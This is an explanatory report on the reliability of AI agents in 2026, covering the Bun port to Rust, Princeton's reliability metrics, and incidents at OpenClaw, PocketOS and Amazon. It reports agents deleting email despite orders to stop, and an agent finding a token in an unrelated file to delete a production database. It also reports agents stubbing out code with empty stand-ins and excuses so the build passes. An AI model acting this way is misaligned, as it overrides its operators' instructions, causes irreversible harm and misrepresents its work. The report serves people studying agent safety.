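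Automatic grading can also overstate agents' success. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to match human evaluators on older models. On newer models, the judge's success rates were too high: 17.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The center says the judge erred because checking a 3D model, like producing one, requires skill with 3D software that agents still lack. A company that uses one agent to approve another's work could be misled in the same way.

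### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

The clearest 2026 example of agents completing a very large job is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 completed the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at list prices.

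Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story, but other people can check the result. Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code, which uses Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files. Anthropic had therefore shipped the new version in a product that many developers use every day. Sumner reported that start-up was about 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

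At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One translated a file or fixed an error, and two others looked for reasons the change was wrong. These reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning. A fourth applied the corrections. At one stage the compiler reported around 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the compounding argument, which assumes agents don't recover from their errors.

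The agents could recover because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were in another language, TypeScript, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output and changing the process when something went wrong.

Two minutes into the main translation run, agents began disrupting each other's work by using commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Sumner added an instruction forbidding those commands, and the work resumed. When he later asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject elaborate excuses for such workarounds, and after a few hours they stopped appearing.

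Written instructions couldn't stop some of the tests from using so much memory and disk space that they threatened the whole machine. Sumner wrote that these tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system limit their memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, but no customers lost anything because the job was running on a rented server.

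The tests also missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, so users are probably much better off.

The port shows that agents can do a year's worth of skilled programming when the goal is clear and the checks are thorough. It is much weaker evidence that they can be left alone with a live system. The agents worked on a separate copy of the code while customers kept using the old version, and Sumner merged the new code only after confirming that the tests were really running and trying the program himself. A company could arrange the same protections for most software projects, but it would find this much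 harder for an agent that answers customers or pays suppliers, because that agent's mistakes immediately reach people outside the company.

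## February 2026: measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A company that lets an agent deal with customers needs to know how predictable the agent's failures are, as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One handles every simple refund and fails at every group booking, so the company can give it the refunds and leave the group bookings to its staff. The other fails unpredictably at both kinds of task, so the company can't avoid its failures by dividing the work. A benchmark that reports only a success rate gives both agents the same score.

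In February 2026 researchers at Princeton University proposed a way to tell such agents apart. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability with 12 metrics across four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers took these dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where good average performance isn't enough. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers later revised the paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, adding newer models and correcting one formula.

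### The four dimensions

Consistency means an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. If an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times and approves it three times, two customers in the same position may get different answers. The researchers also check whether the agent takes similar actions each time, in a similar order and at a similar cost.

Robustness means that an agent still performs well under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request. An agent that books the right flight when asked for "Friday morning" but the wrong day when asked for "Friday AM" is not robust. A robust agent also keeps working when a tool fails briefly or a database returns dates in a new format.

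Predictability is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and it has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its results. If a code-checking agent is right only 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a team that trusts it will block a lot of sound code. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those reports which results to check.

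The study defines safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how serious the consequences are. Two filing agents might each fail at a fifth of their tasks, but one that misnames folders does less harm than one that sometimes permanently deletes documents. A violation counts even if it does no harm. For example, skipping an identity check is a violation even if the caller owns the account, because an impostor could get in the same way. The study leaves out attacks such as prompt injection.

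### The consistency formula

To score an agent's outcomes, the researchers run each task several times and calculate *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Successes in five runs | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |

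An agent that always fails gets a perfect score because its user knows what will happen. The formula measures only whether repeated attempts give the same result, and the success rate already records the failures. Of the two agents that complete 60% of their tasks, the one that always fails at group bookings scores 1, while the other scores 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five on every task.

The score is easier to interpret as a rate of disagreement. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs of the same task end differently is 0.625 × (1 − score), so a score of 0.85 means that about 9% of pairs disagree. Using only five runs also makes an erratic agent score slightly too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five end the same way.

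Princeton University's *Methodology* describes a faulty formula in the first version of the paper. The formula compared two measures of spread that differ by a factor of 1.25 with five runs. Any mix of successes and failures therefore produced a score below zero, which the software raised to zero. As a result, an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded three times in five. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

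In *New Paper*, their announcement of the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Because of the mistake, these figures were actually the shares of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Under the corrected formula, the scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87. Quoting the older figures as consistency scores makes the agents look more erratic than they were.

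### Why safety has its own score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is a separate score, equal to 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because rare disasters barely change an average. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the worst severity, has a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those disasters would lower it by only 0.0025. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't offset any fall in it.

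The separate score has some of the same weakness, since an agent that breaks minor rules in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. A company choosing between these two agents would need to compare the frequency and severity of violations separately.

### How the researchers tested the agents

The revised study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline passenger and changes bookings in a database, and it passes if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

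Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the supplier allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions:

- They gave the agents five rewordings of each task, in which GPT-4o had imitated the typos and abbreviations of real users.
- They simulated failures such as timeouts in the agents' tools.
- They changed the format of data and the names of tool settings.

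After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o read the record to look for broken rules.

### What they found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. This may be because an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid moves, while an open-web search in GAIA can go wrong in many ways.

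The table shows the range of scores on the tracker, along with those of the most accurate agent, which completed 80.0% of its tasks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome each time | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy kept after tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
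| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Share of tasks with no violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Consistency remained weak. About 8% of repeated runs disagreed for the most consistent agent, and 28% did for the least consistent. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models know more ways to approach a task. Some weak agents also earned higher consistency scores by failing consistently. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks but had the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes.

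Calibration improved a good deal, especially in Anthropic's models, but discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, did not improve on GAIA. The most accurate agent was more confident in a success than in a failure about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A company that had a person review this agent's least confident cases would catch few more mistakes than if it chose cases at random.

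Agents coped well with tool failures and less well with rewording. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, but the test software retried each failed call up to three times, so a failure reached the agent in only about 2% of calls. The near-perfect scores therefore show that agents can handle occasional faults, which is easier than handling frequent ones.

Safety improved most clearly, with recent models breaking far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but in the tracker, the average severity of violations was above the "medium" weight of 0.5 for nine of the 15 agents. The medium band also includes violations listed as high severity in the judge's instructions, such as exposing personal data.

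### How large is the gap?

The contrast between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent still has an overall reliability score of 0.69, which leaves other agents little room to score much higher. The contrast is smaller when agents are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The most accurate agent has about 76% fewer failures than the least accurate one, and its reliability shortfall is about 52% smaller. Reliability still lags, but cutting the shortfall by about half is more than a "small" improvement.

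The overall score also depends on accuracy, although the researchers intended the two to be independent. They measure predictability with a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports 90% confidence gets 0.35 if it succeeds at 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds at 80%. Its reliability score rises even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Some of the measured improvement in reliability may therefore be improved accuracy, which would support the researchers' view that reliability itself has advanced slowly.

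### The limits of the evidence

The two benchmarks cover very little of what agents do, and neither involves a company's servers or a user's inbox. In the airline test, each agent made only 130 attempts under normal conditions, five at each of 26 tasks. If an agent did something disastrous once in 1,000 attempts, the researchers would have about a 12% chance of seeing it.

The group used only one agent set-up for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results a lot. Princeton University's *HAL*, the same group's leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, when it ran in a set-up that used Claude Code. Some corrections to the grading also helped, and the group declared the benchmark solved. The reliability study did not test Claude Code or Codex, which many people use.

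The GAIA set-up also had faults. In the first version of the study, agents could reach a file that contained the answers, and many went straight to websites that had published them. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet, which would have counted as perfect consistency. The researchers fixed these problems in the revised version, but similar errors may remain. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), an audit of the HAL leaderboard, found that HAL had stored about half of one agent's airline conversations as failures without grading them. Liu did not audit the reliability study, but it and the leaderboard both rely on the same group's testing software.

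The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is older than most of the models it judged. It may miss a subtle violation by a newer model, or treat a legitimate refund as a mistake. The researchers acknowledge the problem and want people to validate future safety scores.

The agents are out of date too. In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, with none of the Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability diverged between 2024 and early 2026, but it can't show how reliable the best current agents are.

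*Humanity's First Exam*, a newer paper from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap has not closed. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across a whole group. Most errors came from misreading images. The test used questions rather than agent tasks, so its percentages don't apply to agents handling refunds or databases.

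### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures fall on tasks that a company could identify and avoid. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would also be reliable, because it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

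The objection is stronger than this answer suggests, because high accuracy limits inconsistency well before it reaches 100%. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks can score as low as 0.36 for consistent outcomes. At 99%, the lowest possible score is 0.96, however the failures are spread. A much more accurate agent would therefore resolve much of the complaint about consistency.

How accurate an agent must be depends on the job. In their announcement, Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold for unattended, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach it. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years, but they didn't expect this because they thought going from 99% to 99.9% would be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They admit this is a guess, and agents have improved quickly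 since.

Accuracy does much less to limit harm. If an airline's agent handled 10,000 requests a day with 99.9% accuracy, it would still fail ten times a day. Ten misspelt names are a nuisance, but one deleted booking database could ground flights. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an agent broke rules while completing a task. Of the four dimensions, safety is the most likely to still need its own measure as agents become more capable.

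### Assisting a person and acting unattended

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act unattended. A developer can reject a coding assistant's poor suggestion before it takes effect, but nobody checks an unattended customer service agent's wrong refund before it is issued. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts unattended.

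They therefore advise companies to demand more reliability as an agent gains autonomy. A company might set minimum scores for consistency and safety, and keep the agent in a trial environment until it meets them. They also say companies can drop a measure that doesn't suit the work, such as consistency for a brainstorming tool that should produce varied ideas.

The distinction is sound as long as the person really reviews the work. A coding agent in auto mode runs most commands before its user has read them, so it acts unattended even if its maker calls it an assistant.

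Other researchers have begun to build on the advice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum scores before testing and reporting each metric separately, so that a strong score can't make up for a weak one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world. Recoverability is a useful addition. Lemkin's loss at Replit was small only because a rollback worked.

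The Princeton group believes tests like theirs could have exposed the weaknesses in Operator and Replit's agent before release. They may be right about Replit's agent, but OpenAI's own tests had already exposed Operator's weakness. A minimum score would have prevented Fowler's egg purchase only if OpenAI had delayed the launch until Operator met it.

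## February to April 2026: the deleted inbox, the PocketOS database and the dispute over blame

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an AI agent had begun clearing out her email and continued despite her orders to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, a free program released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. Most agents wait for a request, but OpenClaw is always on and acts without being asked, based on the information it has about its user.

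Krebs on Security (2026) notes that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, including email, calendar, files, browser and chat apps. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe told Goldman about asking an agent to have some clothes picked up for dry-cleaning. The agent arranged the pickup by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm it, and reported back. Greenstein was impressed but said OpenClaw shouldn't feel safe for most people.

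Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that executives at Meta and elsewhere had banned OpenClaw from work computers. A researcher at OpenAI claimed to have lost $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet gave everything to a stranger who begged for money.

### How OpenClaw lost the instruction

Yue had tested OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then asked it to check her real inbox in the same way, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The real inbox's size triggered compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces older messages in the conversation with a summary. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost as a result.

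OpenClaw proposed to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue replied "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on until she ran to her Mac mini and shut the program down.

Compaction can explain why OpenClaw started without approval, but not why it ignored three new messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told Yue that the software's built-in stop command is the word "stop" alone. Her messages all contained other words, so OpenClaw may have treated them as ordinary conversation. Yue wasn't sure of the full explanation. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in OpenClaw's files, and thought she might have missed one.

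OpenClaw's developers have since made such a loss less likely. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Compaction*, the software now keeps a copy of the user's active request in the summary, even after repeated compactions. Before compacting, it also reminds the agent to save important notes to a memory file. But older details and pending requests can still be lost if the summary has no room for everything.

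Goldman wrote that OpenClaw had deleted the entire inbox. The agent itself wrote that it had trashed some emails and archived others, hundreds in total. Archived mail still exists, and most email services keep trashed mail for a few weeks, so Yue may have permanently lost very little.

The story spread because of Yue's job. 404 Media put it in the headline, *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, and Fortune (2026) asked what hope others had if even a director at Meta's superintelligence lab struggled with agents. Her mistake had little to do with her specialty, though the worry is reasonable. The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success with it couldn't reveal the problem, but a test on a full-sized copy probably would have. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident, as Mitchell and colleagues had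 warned people would with systems that are usually right.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion did far more damage. Rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use PocketOS software for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. The agent was running in the code editor Cursor and using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

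The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. It needed a token to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. He didn't know it also gave full control of his account at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

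The agent then sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface that lets other programs control its services. Railway deleted the volume holding the production database, along with its backups, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds. Neither Crane nor Railway has explained how an agent working in staging got the production volume's identifier.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane wrote in a post the next day that it had happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Some reports, such as ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), give the date as Friday 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday.

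### The outage and the recovery

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later it still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were still being charged but no longer had accounts.

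Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The disruption as a whole lasted about two days.

Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site in case a data centre fails. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Crane was therefore wrong that no recent copy survived, but he had good reason to believe it, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted all its backups. As in the Replit case, some early coverage treated the loss as permanent. Tom's Hardware called it irretrievable in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database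 in 9 seconds* (2026), then reported the recovery days later.

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API did not. The company knew about the difference. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After Crane's post, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make clearer what each token could do.

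### Who was to blame?

Crane blamed an industry that, in his view, markets safety faster than it builds it. Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying production systems, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane had also paid for Anthropic's flagship model, so critics could not say he should have used a better one. He cited a December 2025 case in which a user told Cursor's agent to run nothing and it ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug.

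He criticized Railway more harshly, for accepting the deletion without confirmation, storing backups with the data and issuing tokens with such wide powers, all while encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform. Most of this is fair, but he was wrong that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, though he admits that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token used to manage the live site's web addresses could perhaps have deleted its database too.

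Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's connection service, which has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent with a command line and a stored token can bypass the service, as the PocketOS agent did.

Other people blamed PocketOS. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions. Commenters at Tom's Hardware said companies are responsible for their own data and shouldn't rely on one backup plan. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* argued that the agent had merely "guessed wrong with root access" and asked why anyone had given it production credentials.

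Crane hadn't meant to give the agent any such permissions. The claim that it merely guessed also comes from its written confession, which is poor evidence of why it acted. A wrong guess about the volume doesn't explain why it looked for a token in an unrelated file. Anthropic's internal incident log describes another agent doing much the same after a login error, so PocketOS's setup can't be the whole explanation. The criticism about backups is stronger, because a company whose customers can't work without its software should keep a recent copy of its data where its hosting provider can't delete it.

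Gary Marcus thought that blaming the user was half right. In *Dario Amodei, hype, AI safety, and the explosion of vibe-coded AI disasters*, he agreed that Crane should have kept separate backups, but wrote that a whole generation of vibe coders now doesn't know to do this, and that coding agents can't be relied on to know it either. His main lesson was that agents don't reliably follow rules, and that a system that can't be trusted to follow its own rules can't be trusted at all.

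The first half of that lesson is well supported, but the second would also count against people, who break rules too. Employers deal with this by limiting what any one person can do unchecked. Marcus wrote in the same essay that coding agents can be astonishing when skilled people use them and check their work closely. His argument is therefore better read as a case for supervising agents than for avoiding them.

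Crane drew a similar conclusion. He told ABC News that he remained "extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day, but that existing tools assume a human is involved. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

### Amazon's "user error"

Two months earlier, Amazon had made the most direct argument for blaming the user. In February the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

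Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon said the misconfigured role, a set of permissions, could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. It then required peer review for production access.

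Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment, so that detail still depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources. The company flatly denied the Financial Times's report of a second outage at AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The explanation about permissions is plausible. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* says Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. But "user error" suggests that the engineers alone chose the risk, and a company that pushes its staff to use an agent shares responsibility for the access they give it. Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and were tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own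 AI tools*.

Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Amazon calls the result AI-powered innovation when the tools work and human error when something breaks. He didn't think the tools were unusually dangerous or the outages unusually bad.

In March Amazon published a second rebuttal, about failures on its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the tool supplied the bad advice. But Amazon is right that its systems shouldn't have let one engineer's error spread so far. The case also shows that having a person take the final step doesn't help much if that person relies on the agent's advice.

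### What would have prevented the loss?

One way to test these claims about blame is to change one thing at a time and ask what would have happened to PocketOS.

| Single change | Who could have made it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops and asks about the credential | Anthropic or Cursor | No deletion |
| The token is stored where the agent can't read it | PocketOS | No deletion |
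| The token can only manage web addresses | Railway | No deletion |
| Deletion needs a confirmation that only a person can give | Railway | No deletion, unless someone approves it carelessly |
| Deletion through the API takes effect after 48 hours | Railway | A short outage and no lost data |
| PocketOS keeps a daily copy with another company | PocketOS | Up to a day of missing bookings, instead of three months |

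Any of the first four changes would probably have been enough, so each side in the dispute can truthfully say that the database would have survived if someone else had acted differently. It makes more sense to ask who could have prevented the loss most easily and reliably, and the answer is Railway. It had already built the 48-hour delay for its dashboard. Extending the delay to the API took only days and protected every customer at once. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample time.

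Cursor and Anthropic had a harder job. They could make an agent more likely to ask permission, but PocketOS's rules already prohibited destructive commands, and the agent ran one anyway. PocketOS could easily have kept another backup. It could also have stored the token elsewhere, but Crane had no reason to think that a token for managing web addresses could delete his database.

The simplest fix for Yue would have been to let OpenClaw read her email but not move or delete it. OpenClaw could still have made suggestions, which was all she had asked for. A correctly configured role would presumably have stopped the change at Amazon, as the company says.

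A careful human assistant would clearly not have made the same mistake in Yue's case. They might have misjudged which emails mattered, but would not have forgotten an instruction to wait and then ignored three messages to stop. Whether a careful engineer would have made Kiro's mistake depends on what the unnamed sources left out. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal repair for a disposable test system, and an engineer who mistook a live system for one might have done it too. An engineer who knew that customers were using the system would have looked for a less destructive repair first. Amazon is right that any tool could have misused the role, but this doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment.

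A careful engineer at PocketOS could easily have created the same overpowered token, since Crane did, and trusted the same backups. But on finding a mismatched credential in staging, that engineer would have asked for the right one instead of searching unrelated files for another and deleting a disk. Even an engineer who decided to delete the disk might well have used Railway's dashboard, which would have left two days to undo the deletion.

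## 2026: limiting an agent's permissions instead of withholding them

An agent that is less careful than a good engineer can still be useful if its mistakes do little harm. This is the main reply to the warnings, and it doesn't depend on better models. Companies have always employed people who sometimes misread instructions, and they protect themselves with restricted accounts, trial systems, backups and approval by another person. The same measures work on agents, though all of them have drawbacks and approval works much worse than most people assume.

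### The ordinary safeguards

Suppose a theatre uses an agent to answer customers' emails, change bookings and maintain the ticket website. Under least privilege, the agent's login can change one booking at a time but can't export the customer list or delete a table. If the agent misreads an email, it can spoil only one booking. But someone has to work out in advance what the agent needs, which is harder than for ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps. If the limits are too tight, the agent gets stuck and somebody has to loosen them.

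Thoughtworks' *Techniques* (2026), part of the software consultancy's April guide, calls principles such as least privilege "non-negotiable defaults". It also describes replacing permanent keys with tokens that soon expire. The PocketOS agent could not have used an expired token, but such tokens can also expire before a long job finishes.

Thoughtworks also considers a sandbox a sensible default for coding agents. But developers can only work in one if it has the tools to build and test their software, a secure way to log in to outside services, and enough memory. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

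Separate test and production systems, which Replit introduced after Lemkin's loss, let an agent experiment without touching live records. The theatre has to pay for a second system, keep it similar to the first, and supply it with realistic test data. Copying real customers' details into the test system creates another place they can leak from.

Read-only access prevents every change, deliberate or accidental. It suits an agent that reports on ticket sales, but if an agent can only read bookings, staff must do all the rebooking. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can send messages.

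When an agent has to make changes, a company can require a person to confirm the ones that can't be undone. On a personal blog, Ou suggests letting an agent read freely, keeping a log of its reversible edits, grouping emails and support tickets for review, and requiring a person's approval for deletions, money transfers and releases to production. Waiting for confirmation delays the work. AWS documentation describes agents whose approvals may take minutes or hours, and a request made at 2 a.m. may wait until morning.

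Delaying deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours, gives people time to notice a mistake. But the theatre pays to store data it no longer wants, and records it should erase at once, such as a leaked password, stay around longer. The delay also doesn't help with changes that delete nothing. If an agent sets every ticket price to zero, the old prices may not be in any queue of deleted items.

A backup stored elsewhere covers that case, as long as the agent has no login for it. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Developer’s AI agent nukes live code and backups* advises keeping backups in more than one form, such as one in the cloud and one on a local disk. Each copy is another set of customers' details to protect. Somebody also has to practise restoring each one, because many firms discover that a backup is faulty only when they need it.

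### Rare accidents over many sessions

Suppose one agent session in 10,000 ends in a destructive action. This rate is illustrative, since the real one depends on the agent, the work and the permissions. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one destructive action in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 63% for 10,000 sessions.

A theatre employee who runs ten sessions every working day runs about 2,500 a year and has a 22% chance of an accident in that time. Twenty such employees run 50,000 sessions and can expect about five accidents. So an agent that poses a tolerable risk to one person may be almost certain to cause an accident somewhere in a company.

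Personal experience is also weak evidence of safety. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. At the illustrative rate of one in 10,000, about 40 of those sessions would have ended in a destructive action, and almost every user could truthfully have reported no trouble. A company would need about 30,000 sessions without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000.

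Suppose losing the booking database permanently would cost the theatre $50,000, while restoring it within the 48-hour delay would cost $500. Suppose also that staff notice the deletion in time nine times out of ten.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one deletion in 10,000 sessions | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 63% | $50,000 |
| An agent half as likely to delete the database | 39% | $25,000 |
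| Delayed deletion | 63% | $5,450 |
| Both | 39% | $2,725 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The delay cuts the expected loss by 89%, even though a deletion is just as likely. Reducing the loss this much without the delay would require an agent about nine times less likely to delete the database. Most of the remaining $5,450 comes from the one case in ten that nobody notices in time, so the next safeguard to add would probably be an automatic alert to the staff.

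This is the strongest argument for limits, but it applies only when the loss can be reversed. A delay after the event won't help if the agent has emailed the customer list to a stranger.

### How carefully people approve

Confirmation should help with those cases if the person giving it is paying attention. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people see so many requests that they stop looking closely at them. In its August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier count.

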